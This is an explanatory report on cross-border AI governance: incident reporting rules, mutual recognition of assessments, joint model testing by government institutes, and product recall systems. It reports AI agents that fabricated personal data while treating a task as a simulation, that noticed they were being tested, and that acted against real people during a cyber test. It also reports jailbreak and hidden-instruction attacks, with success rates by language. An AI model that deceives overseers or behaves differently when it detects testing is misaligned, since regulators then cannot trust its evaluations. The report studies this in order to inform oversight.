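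The company might dispute that this was a "loss of control", arguing that the warehouse had set the agent up badly and that the model did what its instructions implied. In California and New York, the duty to report in this case depends on whether it was a loss of control. The EU requires a report either way, because a death is enough if the model contributed to it.

Reporting rules differ when thieves copy a model's parameters, also called weights, and nobody has been hurt so far. The EU code requires the developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. California and New York require a report of stolen weights only when the theft leads to death or injury, by which time a warning may be of little use.

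The American laws are stricter in another case. A developer must tell both states if a model deceives it to get around its controls, even if no harm has occurred. This duty applies only when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Apart from the cybersecurity cases that the code adds, the EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm or a breach of fundamental rights, so a near miss of this kind might not count. On the other hand, a model that unlawfully discriminates against loan applicants could cause a serious incident in the EU, but the developer wouldn't have to report it to either American office.

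None of the three systems could therefore accept another's reports in place of its own. New York's rules come close to covering California's cases and set a shorter deadline. The EU and the American states each leave out something that the other requires to be reported.

The reports also differ in depth. According to Morrison Foerster, a New York report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher, reproduces the same list. A report under the EU code includes much more, such as the chain of events, a root cause analysis, and what the company thinks the authorities should do. That last item would help a government decide whether to order a recall.

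A company could meet these requirements fairly easily by sending a short report to all three offices within 72 hours and adding details for Brussels later. Getting those reports to foreign regulators afterwards is the larger problem. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, California may share them with its legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the list doesn't include foreign regulators. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* also exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so a ministry in Tokyo couldn't get one through a public records request.

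European law is somewhat more open. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an arrangement that protects it. If the EU and Japan made such an arrangement, the AI Office could pass on the Munich report. California would probably have to go through the federal government or change its own law to do the same.

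### What Article 39 lets foreign assessors do

The AI Act provides for recognition mainly through Article 39, which admits foreign assessment bodies only from countries that have an agreement with the EU. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 39* page, such a body need not meet the EU's own requirements exactly if it ensures "an equivalent level of compliance". Under Recital 127, the Commission should actively pursue such agreements.

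There doesn't seem to be a mutual recognition agreement for AI yet. A 2023 European Commission survey document lists EU mutual recognition agreements with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. An OECD list of the sectors that some of these agreements cover doesn't include AI. The agreement with Japan, for example, applies to electrical products, telecommunications equipment, medicine manufacturing and good laboratory practice.

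An existing agreement does not automatically cover new rules when the law changes. Switzerland's agreement with the EU covers 20 product sectors, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). In 2021 new European rules for medical devices took effect, but the two sides did not update that part of the agreement. From then on, new Swiss devices of medium or high risk needed a certificate from a body inside the EU, as ECA Academy's *EU-Switzerland* reported. At the time, 46% of Switzerland's medical device exports went to the EU.

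The reason was political, since the EU had made the update depend on a wider treaty that Switzerland had just rejected. The two sides signed an updated agreement on 2 March 2026 as part of a broad package, but it will enter into force only with the rest of that package, according to MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026). A country that wants its AI laboratories recognised in Europe should expect the EU to tie recognition to a wider deal in the same way.

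#### Which systems need an outside assessor

Even with an agreement, a foreign body would have limited work to do, because the Act gives outside assessors, called notified bodies, a role only for some high-risk systems. One group is AI in products that already need outside assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. The Act also lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and education, but the European Union explains that only the biometric systems on that list currently involve notified bodies. A provider of hiring software, for example, checks its own compliance and doesn't need an outside assessor.

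This procedure does not cover general-purpose models. The AI Office supervises their providers directly, and no notified body certifies them. If the British institute tested a frontier model, its report would have no standing in the EU under Article 39, although the AI Office could consider it as evidence. The EU's formal route to mutual recognition therefore excludes the models that are used in the most countries and that few governments can test.

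The amended Act lists generative and "agentic" AI among the technologies for which a notified body can seek approval, but these entries describe the technology inside a biometric system or regulated product and do not create a certificate for the model. If a provider builds such a system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission becomes responsible for assessing it before sale. It is unclear whether a foreign body could help with that assessment.

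#### What the postponement changes

Article 39, which sets out the procedure for admitting foreign assessors, has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the EU AI Act's *Article 39* page. The requirements those assessors would check take effect more than two years later. Regulation 2026/1744 moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the Act's own list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU laws.

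This makes an agreement less urgent, but also harder to negotiate in the meantime. Korean officials can't easily show that their laboratories can apply European standards that CEN and CENELEC haven't finished. The EU is also still choosing its own assessors. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which became Regulation 2026/1744, gives notified bodies that already work under other product laws 18 months, until January 2028, to apply for approval under the AI Act. The EU and the United States needed 21 years to recognise all of each other's medicine inspectorates, so an AI agreement by August 2028 would be fast by comparison.

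Some systems will go unassessed for longer. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without certification, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A Japanese maker of diagnostic software therefore has a reason to enter the European market before August 2028. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

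States may come to recognise some AI safety assessments through existing agreements on machinery. The regulation took AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and required the Commission to add matching rules to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. The OECD's list shows that the EU's agreement with New Zealand already covers machinery. If the two sides update that chapter, a New Zealand body could assess AI in industrial robots under an agreement that doesn't mention AI. The Swiss experience suggests that the update wouldn't happen automatically.

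Under the same regulation, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where another EU product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that companies needn't meet both sets of requirements. This requirement-by-requirement comparison is a sensible model for comparing, say, Korean and European rules on record-keeping, but the Act gives the Commission no similar power to recognise foreign laws. Even if the EU did recognise them, its authorities would keep their powers under Articles 79 and 93 to restrict systems and models that prove dangerous.

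### Openings that need no treaty

#### The UNECE arrangement

The arrangement from UNECE, the UN body that also runs the vehicle agreement, is the most direct international attempt to get AI assessments recognised. Individual government agencies can adopt it by signing a declaration, so a toy safety regulator could join without waiting for its foreign ministry. By signing, an agency signals that it accepts third-party assessments of a product's AI, inside or outside existing recognition agreements. In its announcement, UNECE describes the method as non-binding and invites governments to try it on medical devices, electrical appliances or toys.

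It covers products and services with embedded AI, including generative AI supplied as an online service, but not self-driving cars or autonomous weapons. Low-risk products may need no checks, limited-risk products need only the supplier's own declaration, and high-risk products may need an independent assessor.

The arrangement also ties recognition to recall. Agencies are supposed to audit products already on sale, promptly recall those that no longer comply, and make sure other countries receive an alert when the failure is critical. However, the text doesn't define a critical failure or specify who sends the alert. The audits would also use criteria that a product either meets or fails, which is hard to reconcile with the text's own explanation that meeting a standard cannot prove an AI product safe. The arrangement is probably best read as an agenda for regulators who already want to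 work together.

#### Accreditation

Private certificates are already recognised abroad through two networks of national accreditation bodies, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), which have been merging into one organisation. IAF deals mainly with bodies that certify management systems, and ILAC with laboratories and inspection bodies. Members send experts to evaluate each other, much as the Common Criteria countries do, and then agree to treat each other's accreditations as equally reliable.

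Suppose a Brazilian software company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a certification body that the British accreditation service has approved. A German hospital considering the software can have some confidence in the certificate without knowing anything about Brazilian auditors. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what certification bodies must be able to do before they audit AI management systems.

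The networks don't oblige governments to accept a certificate as proof of legal compliance. Membership also doesn't show that a country's accreditation body has any experience with AI, because it may have joined to deal with food laboratories or factory quality systems. The certificates most easily recognised abroad through these networks are about a company's management, and they have all the limits of that kind of certificate.

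#### Trade agreements

Some digital trade agreements have an article on AI, but so far those articles have been about cooperation. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Singapore, Chile and New Zealand signed in 2020, is typical. Its parties "shall endeavour" to promote AI governance frameworks and to take account of internationally recognised principles such as transparency and fairness. A company couldn't use this wording to insist that Chile accept a test done in Singapore.

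Governments have made more practical progress by mapping their voluntary frameworks onto each other. In 2023 Singapore and the United States published a comparison of Singapore's AI Verify testing framework with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company that follows one framework can look up which parts of the other it has already covered. The comparison has no legal force, but officials would need something like it before they could find two sets of rules equivalent.

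#### American state laws

California and New York allow a company to follow federal rules instead of state ones, but only for incident reporting. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as the state's reporting rules. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document then counts as complying with the state's rules. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's new office has a similar power. Congress hasn't yet passed a law on frontier models that the states could designate.

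Neither California nor New York has a provision for foreign law like the one it has for federal law. A developer that reports an incident to the EU's AI Office must still report it to both states, even if the European report is more detailed. The states could fix this fairly easily by copying their existing clauses and replacing "federal" with "foreign", perhaps on the condition that the foreign authority agrees to share what it receives.

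Foreign and international standards do enter US state law indirectly. Brookings notes that a developer's safety framework in California must show alignment with national and international standards. A company can therefore write one framework that draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU code, and publish it everywhere. Texas goes a little further, because its 2025 AI law gives a company a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's framework for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk. Under that wording, a Texas court could give legal weight to a standard written abroad.

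Even California and New York, which have similar laws covering the same companies, have not agreed to accept each other's filings. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final act moved closer to California's in some key definitions but still differs markedly elsewhere, and that New York's office can write further rules.

### How ready 24 governments are

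*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) provides the most systematic count of such arrangements, covering 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and three poorer ones. It is a November 2026 study for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, and its three leaders come from two institutions in Beijing and the University of Cambridge.

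The researchers asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has a channel for reporting AI incidents. They answered from public sources, mainly laws and official websites, and counted actions such as investigations only if they took place between January 2024 and August 2026. A "no" means only that they found no evidence. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and graded each country on each indicator from S, the best, down to D. The grade depends on which conditions a country meets, so a country can't make up for a missing condition by meeting easier ones. S and A count as "relatively stable arrangements".

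Fewer than 30% of the countries got an S or an A on the indicator for mutual recognition and cross-border enforcement. Even this low figure makes the result look better than it is, because of the conditions for an A.

To get an A, a country must have worked with another country on an AI investigation or enforcement, or exchanged information with it. One of its courts or agencies must also have made a decision about a foreign AI provider, and it must have either a way to handle cross-border complaints or a compliance review for foreign services. A country could qualify without any mutual recognition if its privacy regulator fined a foreign chatbot company, exchanged information about the company with a neighbouring country and accepts complaints from abroad.

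Mutual recognition counts only towards an S, and the test for it is weak. The country's accreditation body must have signed an IAF or ILAC arrangement, but it could have done so for reasons unrelated to AI. The share of countries that accept each other's AI assessments is therefore lower than the figure suggests, and the study does not rule out that it is zero.

About two-thirds of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating AI standards. Many governments are therefore writing rules, but few have connected them with other countries' rules. Only about a fifth had such arrangements for reducing risks and controlling deployment. This indicator includes whether the law provides for suspending or withdrawing a system. If that is right, most of these countries would have trouble recalling a system at home, let alone abroad.

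Qiao and colleagues advise governments to compare methods and evaluate models together before they "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". They also want evaluators to state the limits of their tests and to distinguish what a model could do without safeguards from the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Starting with joint evaluations makes sense because AI testers would gain shared experience, which the medicine agencies lacked at first, before anyone had to rely on a foreign result.

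## Can one country rely on another's tests of an AI model?

A country can usually rely on a foreign test that finds something dangerous, because its own experts can try to repeat the finding. It has less reason to rely on one that finds nothing, because that result depends on how hard the testers tried, which tools they gave the model and how they graded its answers. Competent testers make these choices differently. Government institutes have been testing models together since 2024, partly to learn how much the choices matter.

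### How testers run an evaluation

Suppose the British institute wants to know whether a new frontier model could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. It can test what the model can do, ideally with the safeguards off, or test whether the safeguards stop it from helping.

To test ability, the institute might set up a practice server with a hidden flaw and ask the model to exploit it and retrieve a secret code. Testers give the model software for typing commands and reading the results, and limit how much text it can process, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). Then they adjust the instructions and settings until the model performs as well as they can get it to, a process called elicitation. They run each task several times, since a model can respond differently each time, and grade the results. A program can check a secret code, but a free-text answer needs a human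 or a second AI model to grade it. To test safeguards, the institute asks for harmful help, disguising the requests in many ways, and counts how often the model provides it.

Two institutes that test a model of the same name may be testing different systems. The same model may have materially different capabilities depending on which provider runs it, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies. For example, one provider might have compressed the model to save computing power.

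Institutes also differ in how much effort they put into testing. One with ten specialists and a month will usually find more of what a model can do than one with two specialists and a week. Too little effort makes a model look less capable than it is and its safeguards look stronger than they are, so a country that relies on a rushed foreign test is more likely to be falsely reassured than falsely alarmed. Testers can also overstate a model's ability if they refine their instructions on the same tasks they use for the reported results. The guidance suggests refining the instructions on 70–80% of the tasks and keeping most of the rest unseen until the final run.

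The tools a model is given during a test are hard to standardise. Internet access makes a test more realistic, since a real attacker would have it, but it also lets the model look up the answers to a public test or do actual damage. In August 2026 the British institute disclosed that AI agents, which act on their own through software tools, had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Even the institute's own cyber scores from before and after that change may not be comparable.

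### What the institutes learned by testing together

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It took its present name in December 2025, when Britain also became its coordinator (UKTN, *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*, 2025).

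Its first joint exercise, in November 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts, and its performance in several languages. Two larger exercises followed, and their published reports show much more clearly where testers differ.

#### Languages and graders

In February 2025, every member except the United States helped test two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks. Human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

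Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but some gaps were much larger than average. When the Japanese team used prompts designed to override a model's instructions, 63.7% of the attacks on one model succeeded in Japanese, against 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. A Japanese ministry that relied on an English-only test of the first model could have underestimated the success rate of these attacks by more than half.

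The exercise also compared human graders with an AI judge. The humans graded one model's answers to 400 Japanese prompts and found 30 unacceptable. The judge flagged only 11 of those 30 and no others. The model's failure rate was 7.5% according to the humans and 2.8% according to the judge, so under a 5% limit it would have failed with the human graders and passed with the AI judge. Across the exercise, the judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

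Human graders also disagreed with each other. A French and an English grader looked at similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French grader thought they were detailed enough to be useful. The right grade can also depend on a country's law. Canadian graders pointed out that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for misuse, because Eliot's copyright in Canada expired in 2016. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035, so an answer that is harmless in Canada could infringe copyright there.

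#### Agents and settings

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which the same nine members then tested agents. Two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked directly for fraud or for someone's private data. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or with a risk the agent was supposed to notice.

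The agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. These pass rates don't measure safety alone, because on some harmless tasks an agent also failed if it refused or couldn't work the tools. Execution failures affected roughly 30% of the harmless tasks in English. A foreign regulator who saw only the pass rate couldn't tell whether an agent was dangerous or just bad at the tasks. AI judges were also less reliable at grading these tasks than at grading ordinary conversations. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two judges disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks.

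Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran a separate cyber test in which they changed one setting at a time. The results were more encouraging for mutual recognition. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect on the success rate, and doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely raised it. The choice of task set mattered far more. But the two models tested were fairly weak, and UK AISI warns that a low token limit could make a more capable model look worse than it is.

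Chance also played a large part. On one set of 79 tasks, one of the models tried each task ten times, and on 45 of them it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. An institute that ran each task only once could have got quite a different score.

#### Models that notice the test

A model might behave well because it recognises a test, and its result is then weak evidence of how it will behave with real users. In some cases in the agent exercise, agents seemed to behave badly because they thought they were being tested. One agent produced fake personal details for a social security application and described the task as a simulation, adding that people should use such simulations responsibly. If it would have refused a real request, the test overstated the danger.

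Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent appeared to realise that its surroundings were simulated. The true number could be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to the network's guidance, measuring this unspoken awareness is an open research problem. Two institutes could therefore get different results from the same model because one's tests are more realistic than the other's, and neither could easily prove that this was the reason.

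These exercises taught the institutes about methods, but did less to show whether they would reach the same verdict independently. Singapore ran the language tests and the other members mostly graded the answers, although Japan and Australia repeated the runs in Japanese and Mandarin. Chemical and medical laboratories often face a stricter check, in which an organiser sends each one the same sample and compares the results. The network could plant a weakness in a model, give every institute that same model, and see which ones find the weakness.

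### What they have agreed and published in 2026

By February 2026 members agreed on some general principles, such as setting clear objectives, reporting uncertainty and making tests repeatable. They could not agree on how flexible a report template should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The best-practice guidance followed in July, when the network met in Seoul.

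The guidance is useful but covers only automated tests, mainly of ability. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. A government would need guidance on most of these to decide whether to trust a foreign verdict on a dangerous model. The next topic is agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

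The British and American institutes have gone further by testing models together. In November 2024 they published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which UK AISI lists as a pre-deployment evaluation. On 23 July 2026 they published another, of the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to UK AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trails the leading closed American models in cyber ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports, among other measures, how often a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

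A joint test gives a third country some assurance that two teams accept the method, but less assurance that they chose the questions neutrally. NIST, the agency that houses the American institute, said in February that the institute would use the network to advocate for US interests as well as for rigorous measurement (NIST, 2026). China isn't a member of the network.

### Two hundred attempts, two verdicts

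Suppose regulators agree that a model fails if more than 5% of attempts to get past its safeguards succeed. One institute succeeds in 8 of 200 attempts (4%), so the model passes. Another succeeds in 16 of 200 (8%), so the same model fails. The results could differ even if neither institute made a mistake.

To check, assume that both were measuring the same underlying success rate. The best estimate of that rate is 24 successes in 400 attempts, or 6%. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two such results typically varies by chance, is:

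√(0.06 × 0.94 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.0237, or about 2.4 percentage points.

The institutes' results differ by 4 percentage points, or 0.04 / 0.0237 ≈ 1.68 standard errors, which is below the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. If the underlying rate were the same, a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the institutes tested differently, and it doesn't prove that either was careless.

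The same jailbreak data give a 95% confidence interval of 2.0% to 7.7% for the first institute and from just under 5.0% to 12.6% for the second. Both ranges include the 5% limit, so neither institute had enough data for a firm verdict. If the true rate were 6%, two institutes running flawless tests of 200 attempts each would reach opposite verdicts about 45% of the time. Canada's AI safety institute recommends reporting such ranges for almost all evaluations. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives a range of 74% to 89% for a score of 83 out of 100.

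If the institutes' methods really produce success rates of 4% and 8%, each institute needs about 550 attempts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. But a regulator mainly wants to know which side of the limit the model is on. Determining this with the same chance and significance level takes about 480 attempts if the true rate is 8%, 3,500 if it is 4%, and 3,900 if it is 6%.

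Regulators could avoid many false disagreements by allowing a third verdict. A model would pass if its whole range lay below 5%, fail if its whole range lay above 5%, and otherwise need more testing. In 200 attempts, a model would pass with 3 or fewer successes and fail with 17 or more. Both institutes in the example would have to run more tests.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent. If the second institute found one good trick and reworded it 16 times, it made only one discovery, and another thousand rewordings would add little information. The 5% limit may also measure the wrong thing, since an attacker can try again. Over 50 independent attempts, a 4% success rate gives an 87% chance of getting through at least once, and an 8% rate gives 98%, so the two results are nearly the same for a determined attacker. A regulator may learn more from how many expert hours it took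 to find a method that works reliably.

### What a report needs before it can travel

A foreign regulator needs enough detail to repeat the test, or at least to see what it would have done differently. The network's guidance and the Canadian recommendations cover most of what a test report needs to contain. The report should state just as prominently the conditions under which its results expire, because a hosted model can change from one day to the next.

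| Part of the report | What to record | Why another country needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Model identifier, test dates, provider, and how the provider was running the model | The company may now offer a different model under the same name |
| Safeguards in force | Which filters and other protections were on, and which jailbreaks the testers tried | A test with safeguards off measures ability, which may be more than users can get |
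| Protocol | Tasks, tools, instructions, languages, token limits, expert hours and grading rules | Its own testers can repeat the work or spot a weak step |
| Raw results | The model's output on every attempt, each grade, and the confidence intervals | It can regrade the answers under its own law |
| Limits | What the testers left out, signs that the model recognised the test, and ties to the developer | It can see which questions remain open |
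| Expiry conditions | The changes, discoveries or date after which the result no longer counts | It knows when to stop relying on the report |

The cyber exercise shows why a country needs another's raw results as well as a summary. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse at high temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, while Model F was largely unaffected. In its summary of the same exercise, UK AISI attributes the decline to Model F. Somebody probably swapped the labels in one account, and a reader with the raw results could check which is right.

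A test report should state specifically when it expires. A British report on a hosted model might lapse when the company retrains the model, gives it internet access or changes a filter, much as a Common Criteria certificate is tied to one version of a product. Because attackers can learn new ways around a model's safeguards, the report might also lapse when someone publishes a jailbreak that the testers hadn't tried, even if the company has changed nothing.

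### Why safety cases stay close to home

Test results alone can't show that a model is safe enough to use. To show this, some regulators and developers use a safety case, a structured argument that also supports the approval of self-driving cars. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that connect the two.

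In the hospital example, the main claim might be that the model does not create an unacceptable risk of attacks on British hospitals. The developer could argue that the model rarely completes such an attack without expert help, that its safeguards block most requests, and that monitoring catches persistent attackers. The evidence would include cyber tests, jailbreak results and records of how quickly the developer closed suspicious accounts. If someone found a new jailbreak, reviewers could see which part of the argument had failed.

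Engineers developed safety cases for things like aircraft and nuclear plants, which have detailed specifications and known ways of failing. But developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it, and a hospital that builds on someone else's model may not know when that model changes. Lee and colleagues also found inconsistent terminology, so that one team's "robustness claim" could mean something different to another team. They found no reusable structure that works across regulatory regimes.

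Some of the difficulty would remain even with a shared template. Whether a risk is "unacceptable" is partly a legal and political judgement, and Japan may reasonably accept less risk than Britain. The argument may also depend on powers that the company lacks in other countries, such as permission to read users' conversations for signs of misuse. A developer might argue that a diagnostic system does no worse than the doctors it assists, but a clinic in rural Kenya may have no specialist to compare it with.

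For these reasons, another country should be able to rely more on the evidence in a safety case than on its conclusion. Japan could accept the British test results, reject the claim that they show the model is safe enough, and ask the developer for further evidence on Japanese prompts. Chemical regulators already separate test data from conclusions about safety in this way under Mutual Acceptance of Data.

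### Access, independence and secrets

A country can rely on another's tests only if the testers can get the model, and companies don't have to give theirs to Britain's institute. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would give the institute access to its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. A country that had planned to rely on British tests of these models would have had no results to use.

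Outside evaluators who work inside a company can see what a short external test would miss, such as unreleased models or problems during training. But unless the law gives them a right of entry, the company decides whom to admit and on what terms. A Korean regulator could use their report as evidence, but would want to know what the company let them see, whether it made them leave anything out, and whether it could delay an urgent finding.

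A different problem for government institutes is that they may not be free to share what they find. By the time it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI had tested more than 30 models but had mainly shared the results within government and with the companies. Tests about biological or nuclear weapons can contain instructions that nobody should publish, and developers may train future models on any test set that is published.

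Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Under Canada's recommendations, the public might get a general description of a jailbreak while trusted governments and the developer get the details. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposes three reporting tiers for biology tests in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Some network members might not qualify for the most sensitive tier. Kenya, for example, might be warned that a model can help make a pathogen more dangerous, but not receive the evidence it would need to check the warning.

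Better technology could reduce the trust required. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods that would protect both the company's model and the evaluator's questions. In principle, such methods could prove that a test ran on a particular version of the model without revealing the model or the questions.

Governments could also do something simpler now and run each other's test prompts. Kenya, for example, could send the British institute a few hundred prompts in Kiswahili. The institute could run them on a model that only it can access and return the answers, which Kenyan experts would grade by their own standards.

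## How do product safety regimes carry warnings and recalls across borders?

Some faults appear only once people are using a product, however carefully governments test it. Regulators of medicines, consumer goods and aircraft have therefore spent decades building ways to warn each other and get dangerous products out of use. Most of these systems pass on a warning and let the receiving country decide how to respond. The aviation system goes further, and in November 2025 it helped airlines fix nearly all of about 6,000 potentially faulty aircraft in three days.

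### How a warning travels

Suppose a hospital pharmacist in Dublin opens a box labelled as a painkiller, finds vials of a muscle relaxant, and tells the Irish medicines regulator. Under the European Commission's *Management and classification of reports of suspected quality defects in medicinal products* (2026), the regulator should grade the risk within one working day. For a high-risk defect, it then has at most three working days to start managing the problem, or possibly only one if the threat to public health is major. Wholesalers can quarantine their stock in the meantime. The regulator may decide on a recall before it has all the facts if waiting could put patients at risk.

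The Irish regulator then emails regulators abroad, using a contact list that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) keeps up to date. Each authority normally nominates one contact and is supposed to monitor that address at all times. Each authority decides what to do in its own country. Afterwards the Irish regulator checks how many vials the company shipped, how many came back and how many remain in stock. Any gap means some vials may still be in hospitals.

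Warnings and recalls go through much the same stages for toys as for aircraft. Somebody detects a fault, a regulator grades the risk and notifies contact points in other countries, national authorities act, and somebody checks that the product has been removed. The systems differ mainly in how much a notice obliges its recipient to do and whether anyone knows where the products are.

### Medicines

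The Dublin alert would go to EU countries, the EU's mutual recognition partners, the World Health Organization and the members of PIC/S, a cooperation scheme of more than 50 medicine inspectorates. PIC/S's *Procedure for Handling Rapid Alerts and Recalls Arising from Quality Defects* (2017) sorts defects into three classes.

| Class | Danger | Who receives the alert | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
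| I | Potentially life-threatening, such as the wrong drug in the vial | Everyone on the list, including countries that never imported the batch | At the same time as the national action, with phone calls to other time zones if necessary |
| II | Could cause illness or the wrong treatment | Countries that received the batch, or everyone if its distribution is unclear | At the same time if feasible, and within 24 hours of the national notice at the latest |
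| III | Probably no significant hazard | Normally nobody | None |

These limits are less strict than they look because they start when the regulator acts at home, not when the pharmacist finds the vials. A regulator that takes two weeks to decide on a recall can still alert everyone else on time.

An alert informs its recipients but doesn't oblige them to recall anything. Under the European Commission's *Management of rapid alerts arising from quality defects risk assessment* (2026), the EU's version of the procedure, the alert should recommend what other affected authorities do, but each authority decides whether to start a recall and monitors how well its own recall works. An authority may have a good reason not to follow the recommendation. If the faulty batch were Malta's only supply of a life-saving drug, for example, warning Maltese doctors about the defect might be safer for patients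 than leaving them without the drug. The EU guidance tells regulators to consider this.

Recipients must also keep alerts confidential unless the issuing authority agrees to publish them. This probably makes regulators more willing to share early suspicions, but a hospital in a country outside the network may hear nothing until someone issues a public notice.

The network seems to work partly because regulators use it sparingly, and PIC/S warns them not to saturate it with less urgent messages. In 2025 the EMA received 553 reports of suspected defects in centrally authorised medicines, according to its *Key figures in 2025*. It confirmed 167 defects, and companies recalled batches of 11 medicines. None of the recalls was Class 1, and there had been only three Class 1 recalls in the previous four years. Much of the work is therefore deciding which reports don't need an international alert.

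### Medical devices

The medicine alerts exclude medical devices. Regulators exchange warnings about those through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group whose members include the regulators of the United States, the EU, Japan and Brazil. If one of them finds a serious problem with a pacemaker that may also be in use in other countries, it can send the others a standard form called a National Competent Authority Report. The form records the device and manufacturer, the problem, and what the regulator has done about it.

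These reports also only provide information, and each regulator decides how to respond. A regulator in Tokyo might do nothing because Japanese hospitals use a different version of the pacemaker, or it might order a recall under Japanese law.

Regulators don't send a report for every recall. If they did, the few reports that needed a same-day response would be easy to miss. A consultancy counted 898 medical device recalls in Britain and the EU in the last quarter of 2025, or about ten a day (Claims Journal, 2026). Software problems were the third most common cause.

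### Consumer goods

Safety Gate is the EU's alert system for dangerous non-food products, such as toys, cosmetics and electrical appliances. It connects national authorities in the 27 EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. If the Finnish authority finds a banned chemical in a doll, it enters the doll in the system. The other authorities then look for the doll on their own markets and report any action they take.

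After the Finnish alert, the Spanish authority still has to use its own powers to make sellers in Spain stop selling the doll. For serious risks, though, the European Commission can require every member state to act. In 2009 it made them ban products containing dimethyl fumarate, an anti-mould chemical in imported sofas and shoes that had caused painful skin reactions.

National authorities issued a record 4,671 alerts in 2025 and reported 5,794 follow-up actions, such as withdrawals, recalls and stops at the border (European Commission, *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026). That is only about 1.2 follow-ups per alert among 30 countries. Many products never reach most of these countries, so the low ratio doesn't mean that most of them ignored the alerts, but it gives little assurance that the products are off the market.

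Online sales make it harder to carry warnings and recalls across borders. In 2025 the European Commission used an automated tool to scan more than 1.6 million websites and found over 20,800 products on offer that were already listed as dangerous on Safety Gate. A seller can take down a listing and relist the same product under another name.

The OECD's GlobalRecalls portal, launched in 2012, is a wider but weaker system. Governments supply their recall notices, and anyone can search them. The portal imposes no duties, and a notice normally appears after at least one country has started a recall. It is more useful to a parent buying a second-hand cot, or to an inspector in a country with no testing laboratory, than to an authority facing an emergency. The number of notices is also a poor measure of how many products are dangerous, because a cot that Canada, Australia and the United States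 recall can appear three times.

### Aircraft

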